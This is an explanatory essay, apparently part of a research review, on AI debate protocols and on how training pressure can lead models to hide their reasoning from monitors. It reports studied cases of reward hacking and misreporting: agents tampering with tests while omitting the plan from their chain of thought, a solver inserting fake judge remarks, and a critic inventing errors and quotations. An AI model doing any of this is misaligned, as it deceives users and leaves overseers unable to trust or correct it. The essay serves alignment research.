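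Counting prime numbers shows how such a debate works. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 170. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and gives 95 below 500 and 75 above. The first figure is correct, but the true number above 500 is 73, so Bob challenges that half. Alice has to split it again, and since 75 is false, at least one of the new figures must be false too. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number, such as whether 901 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 17 × 53. If Alice had said 168, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. Each extra split doubles the range that the agents can cover, so 100 splits are enough for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, and the judge still only adds figures and tests one number.

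The judge may not need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for a class of problems slightly larger than PSPACE, the number of places in the transcript the judge must look at grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Doubling the question's length therefore adds only a constant amount of reading.

These results assume that both agents play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob could choose the correct half to challenge only by knowing how many primes each half contained, which is an enormous calculation for numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰. The judge must also be right about the final step, but people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. An honest agent could lose if its refutation uses a premise the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting or training better ones, and finding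 out which questions people judge badly. They describe the complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power caused trouble when researchers tried debate with people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on experiments with human debaters and judges. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning was convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent could counter this tactic by questioning a copy of the agent saved when it made the statement. The copy wouldn't know where the debate had gone next. But they had no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

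Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate whether a very large number is prime. The number is the product of two large primes. Both agents know from a quick test that it has factors, but the test doesn't find them, and no known method can find them efficiently. Alice claims the number is prime, divides all the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false but can't tell which. If Bob picks a range, Alice divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same assertion about each. Bob would have to factor the number to be sure of picking a range that contains a factor each time.

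The judge can't solve the problem by checking a few steps. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the argument looks the same to the judge as an honest one. The judge also can't distrust every long argument that Bob objects to, because a dishonest Bob could claim that a correct argument must have a mistake somewhere.

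Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime example would defeat debate in practice, since an honest agent could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing for them. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about a ball on a string. For each one they studied, they believed a debater could build a false argument that the judge could not distinguish from an honest one. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats the process. Some of the subclaims will be false, but the debater does not need to know which.

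Rivalry encourages this kind of obscuring, because an agent with a false answer does better with a long argument than with a short one that its opponent can refute. Gentzkow and Kamenica's model excludes the problem by assuming that no party can drown out another's information, for example by sending many useless messages.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough for someone to find an error by searching or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity theory, this reduces the reach of debate from PSPACE to MA, roughly the questions with a short proof that a judge can check using random choices. They believe that many important decisions lack arguments of either kind. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer from long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that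 a layperson could verify step by step.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, makes the argument. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol randomly draws a yes or no using Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small opening payment if the draw matches its answer.
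2. Alice states whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each combination of true and false is.
4. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether it makes the original claim true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", Alice's payoff is a weight multiplied by this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If Alice said "too high", the sign is reversed, and "about right" pays zero.
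5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the agents repeat the process on it. When they reach a claim small enough for a human to judge, the human's verdict replaces the random draw.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. Alice therefore profits by spotting where Bob's probabilities are wrong and in which direction.

An obfuscated argument might have ten steps, one of them false, with neither agent knowing which. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false, with a 10% chance for each. These estimates are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from step 4 of the protocol. Alice then picks a step and says that Bob's 90% probability that it is correct is too low. Nine times out of ten, the human finds the step correct and Alice gains 0.1. One time in ten, the step is false and Alice loses 0.9, so its average gain is zero. Bob can therefore counter the argument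 by giving accurate probabilities, without knowing which step is false. Alice also misses the opening reward, which it would have received for giving the true answer.

Bob might also try to cast doubt on a good argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this with a condition called ρ-stability. In a ρ-stable argument, if Bob's chance of error on every subclaim is at most ε, the chance of getting the conclusion wrong is at most ρ × ε. Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. If eight of 12 studies are positive, at least two of the eight must be unsound before the claim fails. To make the conclusion 40% doubtful, Bob must therefore make the positive studies at least 10% doubtful on average, so ρ is 4.

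The payoffs grow by a factor of ρ at each stage because Bob can dilute an error. If the agents break the claim down once before the human check, the weights are 1/16 for the opening payment, 1/4 for the middle stage and 1 for the human check. The table shows Alice's expected payoff when the claim is true and Bob either admits it or gives it a probability of only 60%.

| Stage | Bob reports 100% | Bob reports 60% |
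|---|---|---|
| Opening payment | 0.0625 | 0.0375 |
| Consistency with the subclaims | 0 | 0 |
| Human check of one study | 0 | 0.1 |
| Alice's total | 0.0625 | 0.1375 |

In the second column, Bob stays consistent by giving each positive study a 10% chance of being unsound. Alice picks one, the human confirms it is sound, and Bob loses more than it gained at the start.

A correct argument can lose if it fails the stability condition. Suppose, under the same weights, that Alice presents a correct proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says one step is false, giving each step a 1% chance of being the false one. Alice loses the full 0.0625 at the opening and wins back only 0.01 at the human check. Bob would respond the same way to a false proof with one hidden error, and the protocol can't distinguish the two, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen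 and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. For mathematics, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every subclaim and its arguments are stable, honest play earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost all questions, whatever Bob does, where d is the number of times the agents break a claim down. Second, for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob limits Alice's average payoff to the share of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin. With ρ = 4 and d = 1, an Alice that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.05 plus the margin, compared with 0.0625 for one that is always right. The second part holds even when Alice's arguments are unstable or obfuscated.

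Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The theorem's bound on how much more includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 69 billion for the 12 studies, so in practice Alice would have to group the studies into a few subclaims. Longer debates weaken the incentive to be honest. With ρ = 4 and ten stages, the guaranteed payoff is about one four-millionth of the largest weight.

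The theorem also proves only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, which nobody training the agents on hard questions would have. Training has to find Bob without those answers. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of this game, and the models did not settle into honest play.

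### Winning arguments and private reasoning

Even if debate worked exactly as its designers hope, it would reward an agent for arguments that withstand rebuttal, whether or not those arguments produced its answer. Barnes and Christiano considered identifying obfuscated arguments by looking for a mismatch between an agent's argument and how it reached its answer, but honest debaters have this mismatch too. An honest agent may reach its answer through intuitions and shortcuts that a judge has no reason to accept, and then need a different argument for the debate. Prover-estimator debate adds to this pressure, because an agent that found its answer through a delicate chain of reasoning gets a higher reward for presenting a stable argument instead.

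A rival can expose a false step in an agent's argument or a fact it omitted, but it can't read the agent's private chain of thought. Suppose Alice recommends the first contractor on a list because judges in training tended to accept the first name, and then defends the choice with accurate figures on price and quality. Her rival, Bob, can dispute the figures or mention a lawsuit that Alice left out. But Bob has no evidence of how Alice chose, and a judge asked which contractor is better has no reason to reward him for questioning it.

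The user may not see the argument either. Irving and colleagues note that after training, developers can end the debate as soon as the agents have given their answers. The threat of a rival would have shaped the answer during training, but the agents would not have to explain it.

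## The view that hiding comes from what the reward reads, not from rivalry

Developers, unlike rivals, can read an agent's private reasoning, and their training methods can change it whether or not the agent competes with anyone. On the third view, this training leads agents to hide their reasoning, and competition matters only if it changes which text affects the reward.

### How one reward changes every word

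A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on everything before it. The probability of a whole attempt y is the product of these probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y) = log π(y₁) + log π(y₂ | y₁) + … + log π(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π is the model with its current weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The attempt y includes both the chain of thought and the output that follows it. Training tries to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all possible attempts. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the weights to raise that average fastest. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y), the gradient works out as:

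∇(average reward) = average of R(y) × [∇log π(y₁) + ∇log π(y₂ | y₁) + … + ∇log π(y_T | y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

This is the policy gradient. The same reward multiplies every term in the brackets, so if an attempt consists of 900 tokens of private reasoning and 100 tokens of output, a high reward for the output makes all 1,000 tokens more likely. Developers usually replace R with a measure of how far the attempt beat the average, as DeepSeek did, and limit the size of each step.

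A single update reinforces useless sentences along with useful ones, but the accidental effects tend to cancel out over many attempts. A sentence that doesn't affect the reward appears in both good and bad attempts, while one that tends to precede a high reward becomes more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures, because arguments about which traits training favours have so far been mostly qualitative.

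### When the reward reads the reasoning

Suppose a coding agent cheats on half of its tasks by tampering with the tests, and states the plan in its private reasoning half the time it cheats. Cheating always passes the tests, and honest work passes 40% of the time. Passing earns one point, and the developer may subtract a point either for stating a plan to cheat or for cheating. The table shows how far the reward for each kind of attempt is above or below the average.

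| Attempt | No penalty | Penalty for stating the plan | Penalty for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and states the plan (25%) | +0.30 | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Cheats without stating it (25%) | +0.30 | +0.55 | −0.20 |
| Works honestly (50%) | −0.30 | −0.05 | +0.20 |

Training without a penalty makes cheating more common but doesn't favour silent cheating over cheating the agent states in its reasoning. If the agent is penalised for stating its plan to cheat, training reinforces only silent cheating, and even honest work becomes slightly less likely. Penalising the cheating itself would work best, but a developer who could always detect cheating from the agent's actions would have little need to read its reasoning.

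Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of penalty at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model from the same family as o3-mini on coding tasks, and it learned general-purpose ways to pass the tests without writing working code. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the agent and caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% when it could read only the agent's actions and outputs.

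Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the agent lost reward when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the agents still cheated at a significant rate but stopped revealing the intention in their reasoning, so the monitor could no longer detect most of the cheating it had caught before.

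The agent in Baker and colleagues' experiment had no opponent, so a model can learn to hide its reasons without rivalry. The experiment doesn't show whether a rival would have made the hiding worse.

The problem extends beyond chains of thought. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that penalising whatever a monitor flags can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. When the monitor flags an attempt, their alternative confines the update to a designated set of weights, which the developers delete after training. In tests with small models and simple monitors, this prevented cheating, including some the monitors couldn't detect.

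A reward can also affect reasoning without anyone judging its content. Developers often include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its token probabilities away from those it had before training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about flaws in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws. The models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning matched its later actions in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one. A possible explanation is that the model rarely wrote about cheating before training, so the penalty made it less likely to start. But the observation comes from two runs, which could have differed for other reasons.

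Developers may have harmless aims when they reward reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues list making the reasoning shorter, keeping its steps valid, matching a certain style and avoiding offensive content. DeepSeek's rewards for reasoning in the right language and for safe reasoning are also examples. Such rewards aren't meant to make the model hide anything, but they give it a reason to write something other than what would most help it reach the answer.

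### When the reward reads only the output

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes the incentive in the middle column of the table, but training on outputs can still change the reasoning. Researchers call this effect spillover.

Spillover can happen because a model's output depends on what it wrote earlier. Suppose Alice, the mathematics solver, mentions a doubt in its private reasoning on half of its attempts. Its written solution repeats the doubt in 60% of those attempts and expresses a doubt in 10% of the others. The judge gives a reward of 1 to a confident solution and 0 to a doubtful one. Attempts with a doubt in the reasoning earn 0.4 on average, compared with 0.9 for the rest, so the policy gradient makes private doubts rarer even though the judge never reads them.

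Alice could also learn to stop repeating its private doubts in the solution. Attempts with and without private doubts would then earn the same reward, so the pressure to remove doubts from the reasoning would disappear. How much doubt remained in the reasoning by then would depend on whether Alice had been faster to stop writing doubts there or to stop repeating them in the solution.

The second cause of spillover is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output. Suppose a much simpler model has one weight that affects the expression of doubt everywhere and another that affects it only in the output. The log-odds of a doubt in the output (the logarithm of the chance of a doubt divided by the chance of none) are the sum of the two weights, while the log-odds in the reasoning equal the shared weight alone. Both weights start at 0, which gives a 50% chance of doubt in each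 place. Training against doubtful outputs lowers the two weights equally. When both reach −1, doubts appear in 12% of outputs and 27% of chains of thought. The reasoning has no influence on the output in this model, so making it less doubtful doesn't increase the reward. It becomes less doubtful only because it shares a weight with the output.

Real models use most of the same weights for reasoning and output, and Korbak and colleagues warn that training outputs to look good to a preference model (a model that predicts which answers people will like) could affect the reasoning in this way. They also describe slower routes. If people who rate answers can see the chain of thought, it may influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings can then carry that influence into later training, even when the reward is computed without the reasoning. Developers who read chains of thought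 to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks may have a similar effect, because the loopholes that remain are the ones models exploit without mentioning them.

Training can remove only so much of a model's written reasoning. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information flows upward through a fixed number of layers each time the model writes a token. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Korbak and colleagues conclude that a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, so training that eliminated this text would also lower the reward. They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud, which a model could lose without getting worse at the task.

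In the example with Alice, training would preserve the doubt if it helped Alice find errors, since better answers would earn more reward. Training might not preserve a doubt that didn't improve the answers. The need for working memory also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, or that the model will write down its motives along with its calculations. For example, an agent may need several pages to plan how to fix a program but only a moment to decide to deceive the user about it.

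### Accidental grading at OpenAI

OpenAI has had a policy against grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. In 2026 it disclosed that a new automated system had found past training that violated this policy. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. During part of their training, the language models that scored their attempts could read the chains of thought. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

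The safety organisation Redwood Research saw an early draft of OpenAI's report and assessed its evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI mainly argued that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and that the models' monitorability scores, calculated with the method of Guan and colleagues, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and saw no effect on the monitorability score.

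The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accident would otherwise have caused. The rest concerned effects too narrow for either measurement to detect. For example, if a model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the reward only in those cases, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. Its monitorability score would then not change. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, so this would involve only about 15 attempts in every million. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed such goals, or other worrying statements, at perhaps 3%.

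A few attempts per million can still be a lot of training. OpenAI found that graders that could read the reasoning agreed with graders that couldn't about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Redwood Research thought that the difference in prompts might itself cause 3% disagreement, in which case the comparison could miss a 1% effect. The reviewer guessed that the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. The reviewer thought even this might be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly monitorability deteriorates.

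OpenAI had anticipated part of this objection and run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received, and the properties OpenAI checked did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties, including how confident the reasoning sounded. But training may change some properties faster than others, and a rare admission of a bad goal may disappear sooner than a general tone of caution.

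Even in the bad scenario, the chain of thought would probably still reveal a harmful action that the model had to plan. But the developers would lose early evidence that the model had harmful goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem. The reviewer also said that OpenAI's account could reassure a reader who trusted the company but would not convince one who suspected selective reporting, because some of its claims rested on evidence that OpenAI did not share.

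Similar accidents had already happened at Anthropic, where the reward function could read about 8% of chains of thought in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake. It also noted that Anthropic's safety case for its models relied little on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

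These episodes show that a reward can easily come to depend on text developers meant to leave ungraded, but they are weak evidence that a small amount of grading causes hiding. Redwood Research suspects that two other causes may matter more: spillover, which researchers have observed in practice, and training new models on text from older ones whose reasoning was already hard to monitor. It therefore warned against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought, because a company could do that perfectly and still end up with reasoning that reveals little.

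### Whether to leave private reasoning alone

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. They asked companies to develop tests of monitorability, publish the results in the documents that accompany new models, and weigh those results when deciding what to train or release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a company might release an earlier version of the model.

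By December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, had reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. The recommendation had also become awkward for OpenAI. Safety researchers said its Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 paper.

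Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation for or against showing the chain of thought to users. Users could spot and report problems, but a company whose customers read the reasoning would want it to look safe, to avoid legal or reputational trouble. The company might then train the model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable, which would make the published text less informative than the private text had been.

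The main objection to leaving reasoning unoptimised is that developers lose a chance to improve it. If training rewards only good outputs, a model might learn to work out what its graders want and supply it, whatever its own aims. Rewarding good reasoning might instead reinforce the motives that developers want the model to have. Korbak and colleagues accept that some supervision of reasoning could substantially improve a model's behaviour, and say a company might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement.

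A grader can judge only the text. If it can't distinguish a model with good motives from one that writes as if it had them, the reward reinforces both, just as a penalty for stated plans rewards silent cheating. This objection is weaker against rewards that don't depend on the reasoning looking good. For instance, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output, and monitorability improved. So optimising the chain of thought doesn't always make it less revealing, because the outcome depends on what the reward favours.

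### What a rival adds to the pressure

The policy gradient also lets us work out when rivalry should matter. Suppose two agents forecast without seeing each other's text, and training rewards each with its own score minus the other's. Subtracting the rival's score lowers the expected reward for every possible attempt by the same amount. This can't make every attempt less likely, because their probabilities must still add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as if the agent were rewarded with its own score alone, so making the reward relative has no effect on what the agent discloses.

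An agent trained for a single prize might learn to reason in its chain of thought about exaggerating its forecast. But if the reward depended only on the forecast, the agent would gain nothing by hiding this reasoning, and a developer who read it could learn that the reported number was not the agent's real estimate.

The same inference applies to debate. When neither the judge nor the opponent can read an agent's chain of thought, as in the mathematics debates of Kenton and colleagues, competition gives the agent no direct reason to distort it. If either could read it, the agent would have the same reasons to shape its chain of thought as it has to shape its visible explanation.

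Rivalry could still affect private reasoning through spillover, and the direction of the effect would depend on which solutions win. In the earlier example, the judge rewarded confident solutions and private doubts became rarer. Now suppose that Bob usually finds a doubt that Alice leaves out, so that solutions admitting a doubt earn 0.5 and solutions omitting it earn 0.2. Attempts with a doubt in the private reasoning then earn 0.38 on average and attempts without one earn 0.23, so training makes private doubts more common. If Bob were a weak opponent who missed most omissions, training would still make private doubts rarer. These figures are invented. To find out how large either effect is in real models, an experiment would have to vary the opponent and the grader's access to the reasoning separately.

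Some evidence suggests that an agent's beliefs about its reward affect its honesty even when it has no opponent. Researchers at OpenAI trained a model on invented documents about situations in which a rule prevents an agent from finishing its task. The documents specified whether the agent would be rewarded for secretly breaking the rule or for admitting failure, and the model's honesty in later tests depended on which it thought its grader rewarded. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to its grader's preferences. That increase may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

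## Does debate training produce clearer arguments or more misleading ones?

A debater can win by pointing out a real flaw in its opponent's argument, or by convincing the judge of a flaw that doesn't exist. The case for debate assumes that the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, but we can only find out which strategy a model learns by training it. Most debate experiments have prompted models to argue without training them on the verdicts. The most informative exception is the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a solver, Alice, and a critic, Bob, compete for the judge's eight votes.

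### How the training worked

Alice and Bob are the same model with two different prompts, and that model is in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. On its own, the judge solves about 67% of the problems held out from training. Alice starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

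Alice's reward is its share of the votes, r, and Bob's is the rest, 1 − r. To train Bob, the system samples several critiques of one of Alice's solutions. Suppose the solution is correct, and Alice gets all eight votes after one critique, seven after another and five after a third. Bob's rewards are 0, 0.125 and 0.375, so training makes critiques like the third more likely, whether Bob found a step that Alice skipped or made up an error.

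The researchers compared debate with two other ways of rewarding Alice.

| What decides Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Checker compares the answer with a verified one | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate's advantage of 2.1 points is about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the verified answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate reached the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high. A developer without verified answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

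### What happened to the judge

The researchers measured how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct answers and FP wrong ones, and rejects FN correct answers and TN wrong ones. Suppose Alice solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 65 of her correct answers and 10 of her wrong ones, so she wins 75% of the time and the MCC is 0.63. If Alice becomes more persuasive without solving any more problems, the judge might accept 68 correct answers and 25 wrong ones. She then wins 93% of the time, but the MCC falls to 0.25.

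When Alice was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy eventually fell too. Alice learned to add comments to its solutions in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who wasn't taking part. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

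In one of these problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile over the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive before the secretary typed anything else and answered 128, which the judge accepted. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the older letters are finished. Alice's visible solution included the remarks "Bob can't find flaws" and "Easy win", along with repeated mentions of being rewarded.

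Alice had no opponent here, so this result supports the third view, that an agent learns to mislead in whatever text its reward depends on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provided earlier evidence of this with human judges, finding that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but wrong answers. Alice's tricks were much cruder, and a person reading the letter solution would probably have noticed them.

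With Bob in the game, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop the same tricks. Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed. The accuracy figures cover only final answers, so the evidence that debate improved Alice's explanations comes from reading transcripts.

The judge's mistakes may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas each problem may need different mathematics.

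### What the critic learned

Some of Bob's critiques worked as the theory of debate predicts. In one problem, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. Alice worked out a lower limit for one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. Bob explained in under 100 words that it couldn't, because the equation for the three numbers would then have only one real solution. Alice's answer was about 15.86, while the true minimum is about 15.97. The judge checked Bob's point at length and ruled against Alice.

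But Bob also attacked correct solutions. In another problem, Alice correctly found two values of x and checked a special case separately. Bob claimed that this check contradicted the rest of the solution. The judge went through the algebra and rejected the objection.

Bob's default prompt describes it as an "Honest Broker" and tells it to confirm solutions that are correct. Early in training Bob often did so, but by the end it rarely did. It behaved the same way as a Bob prompted to give the strongest evidence against Alice. This happened because Bob gets close to no reward for admitting that a solution is correct, but gets 0.125 for a quibble that wins one vote. Training therefore led Bob not to tell the judge that it had found no error, which the judge needed to know. This is evidence for the first view, that competition punishes disclosure.

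With the standard judge, honest criticism still earned more reward. Bob convinced the judge when he identified steps that Alice had skipped. Quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, occasionally won some votes but rarely a majority.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob came to rely mainly on bluffing. It invented quotations from Alice's solutions and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. The judge performed best when it read Alice's solution, Bob's critique and Alice's rebuttal, and worst when it read only the solution. With the rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as it had been under the standard judge without one. But Alice's rebuttals were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob, so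 the verdicts improved without the debaters becoming more candid. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal made no difference.

Kenton and colleagues compare Bob to a motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer. Bob's false objections are useful if they push Alice towards solutions that nobody can fault. This is a reasonable way to train Alice, but a user couldn't rely on Bob's critiques to explain what is wrong with an answer.

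Bob stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training, so the researchers tested whether rewarding honesty would produce a better critic. They kept Alice fixed and used the verified answers to train Bob. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

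The researchers also instructed the players to mislead. Alice's prompt asked for a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first Alice complied, sometimes clumsily, writing things like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, probably because that was the easier way to win. This happened with or without a critic, although accuracy again held up better with one.

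Training did not correct Bob in the same way. When prompted to mislead the weakened judge, Bob invented arithmetic errors and kept doing so throughout training because the judge believed them. Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did against an ordinary Bob. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction to deceive is a fairly mild test, and they have not yet tried debate on a model that learned to deceive in earlier training.

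### Why Bob needed a word limit

All of these results come from debates that limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary experiments without a limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then deducted reward in proportion to how far a critique exceeded the limit, but did not restrict the length of Bob's private reasoning.

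A stronger critic can make Alice worse because Alice learns from the difference in reward between its correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose the judge gives correct solutions 75% of its votes and incorrect ones 30%, so that being right adds 0.45 to Alice's reward. This difference shrinks if Alice persuades the judge to accept almost everything, as happened without a critic, or if Bob persuades the judge to reject almost everything. Either way, Alice gets about the same reward whether it is right or wrong, so training stops favouring correct answers.

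Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. These limits sometimes prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly. A critique of the minimum-value problem fits into 100 words, but a critique of a long proof or a research plan might not. The limits also don't remove the incentive to mislead, since Bob still used capital letters and announced "catastrophic" flaws.

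Kenton and colleagues believe that, with current models and rules, debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their results therefore support debate with carefully chosen limits, though these also restrict how much the critic can disclose. The researchers hope better rules or stronger judges will allow longer critiques.

### Two other training experiments

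A concurrent experiment with a similar design had a less reassuring result. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a much smaller Llama model. Training with debate produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

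Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse, as long as correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge's acceptance rate falls from 90% to 20% for correct solutions and from 50% to 5% for wrong ones, a correct solution still receives 0.15 more reward on average, so the solver keeps learning even though the judge rejects most of its correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to the choice of problems. They think the other team limited its model's reasoning to 768 tokens because the model could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas their own model worked on harder problems and had more to learn. The critics also had different opportunities to mislead. The Qwen critic could write several hundred words and spoke last in the four-turn version, while Bob could write at most 150 words and Alice spoke last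 in the three-turn version. Each version of the Qwen experiment was run only once, so the results can't show which of these differences mattered.

Guan and Hou trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long stories. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim. The estimator often gave probabilities near 50% even though it had the story in its prompt. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training.

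Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't give models a signal they can learn from through reinforcement learning. Their experiment can't rule out the simpler explanation that the models were too small for the task. It also provides little evidence about concealment, because they kept the debates too short for most kinds of obfuscation and did not measure whether the prover hid errors. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities rather than to beat the prover, so it wasn't really competing either.

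### A rival or just a second opinion?

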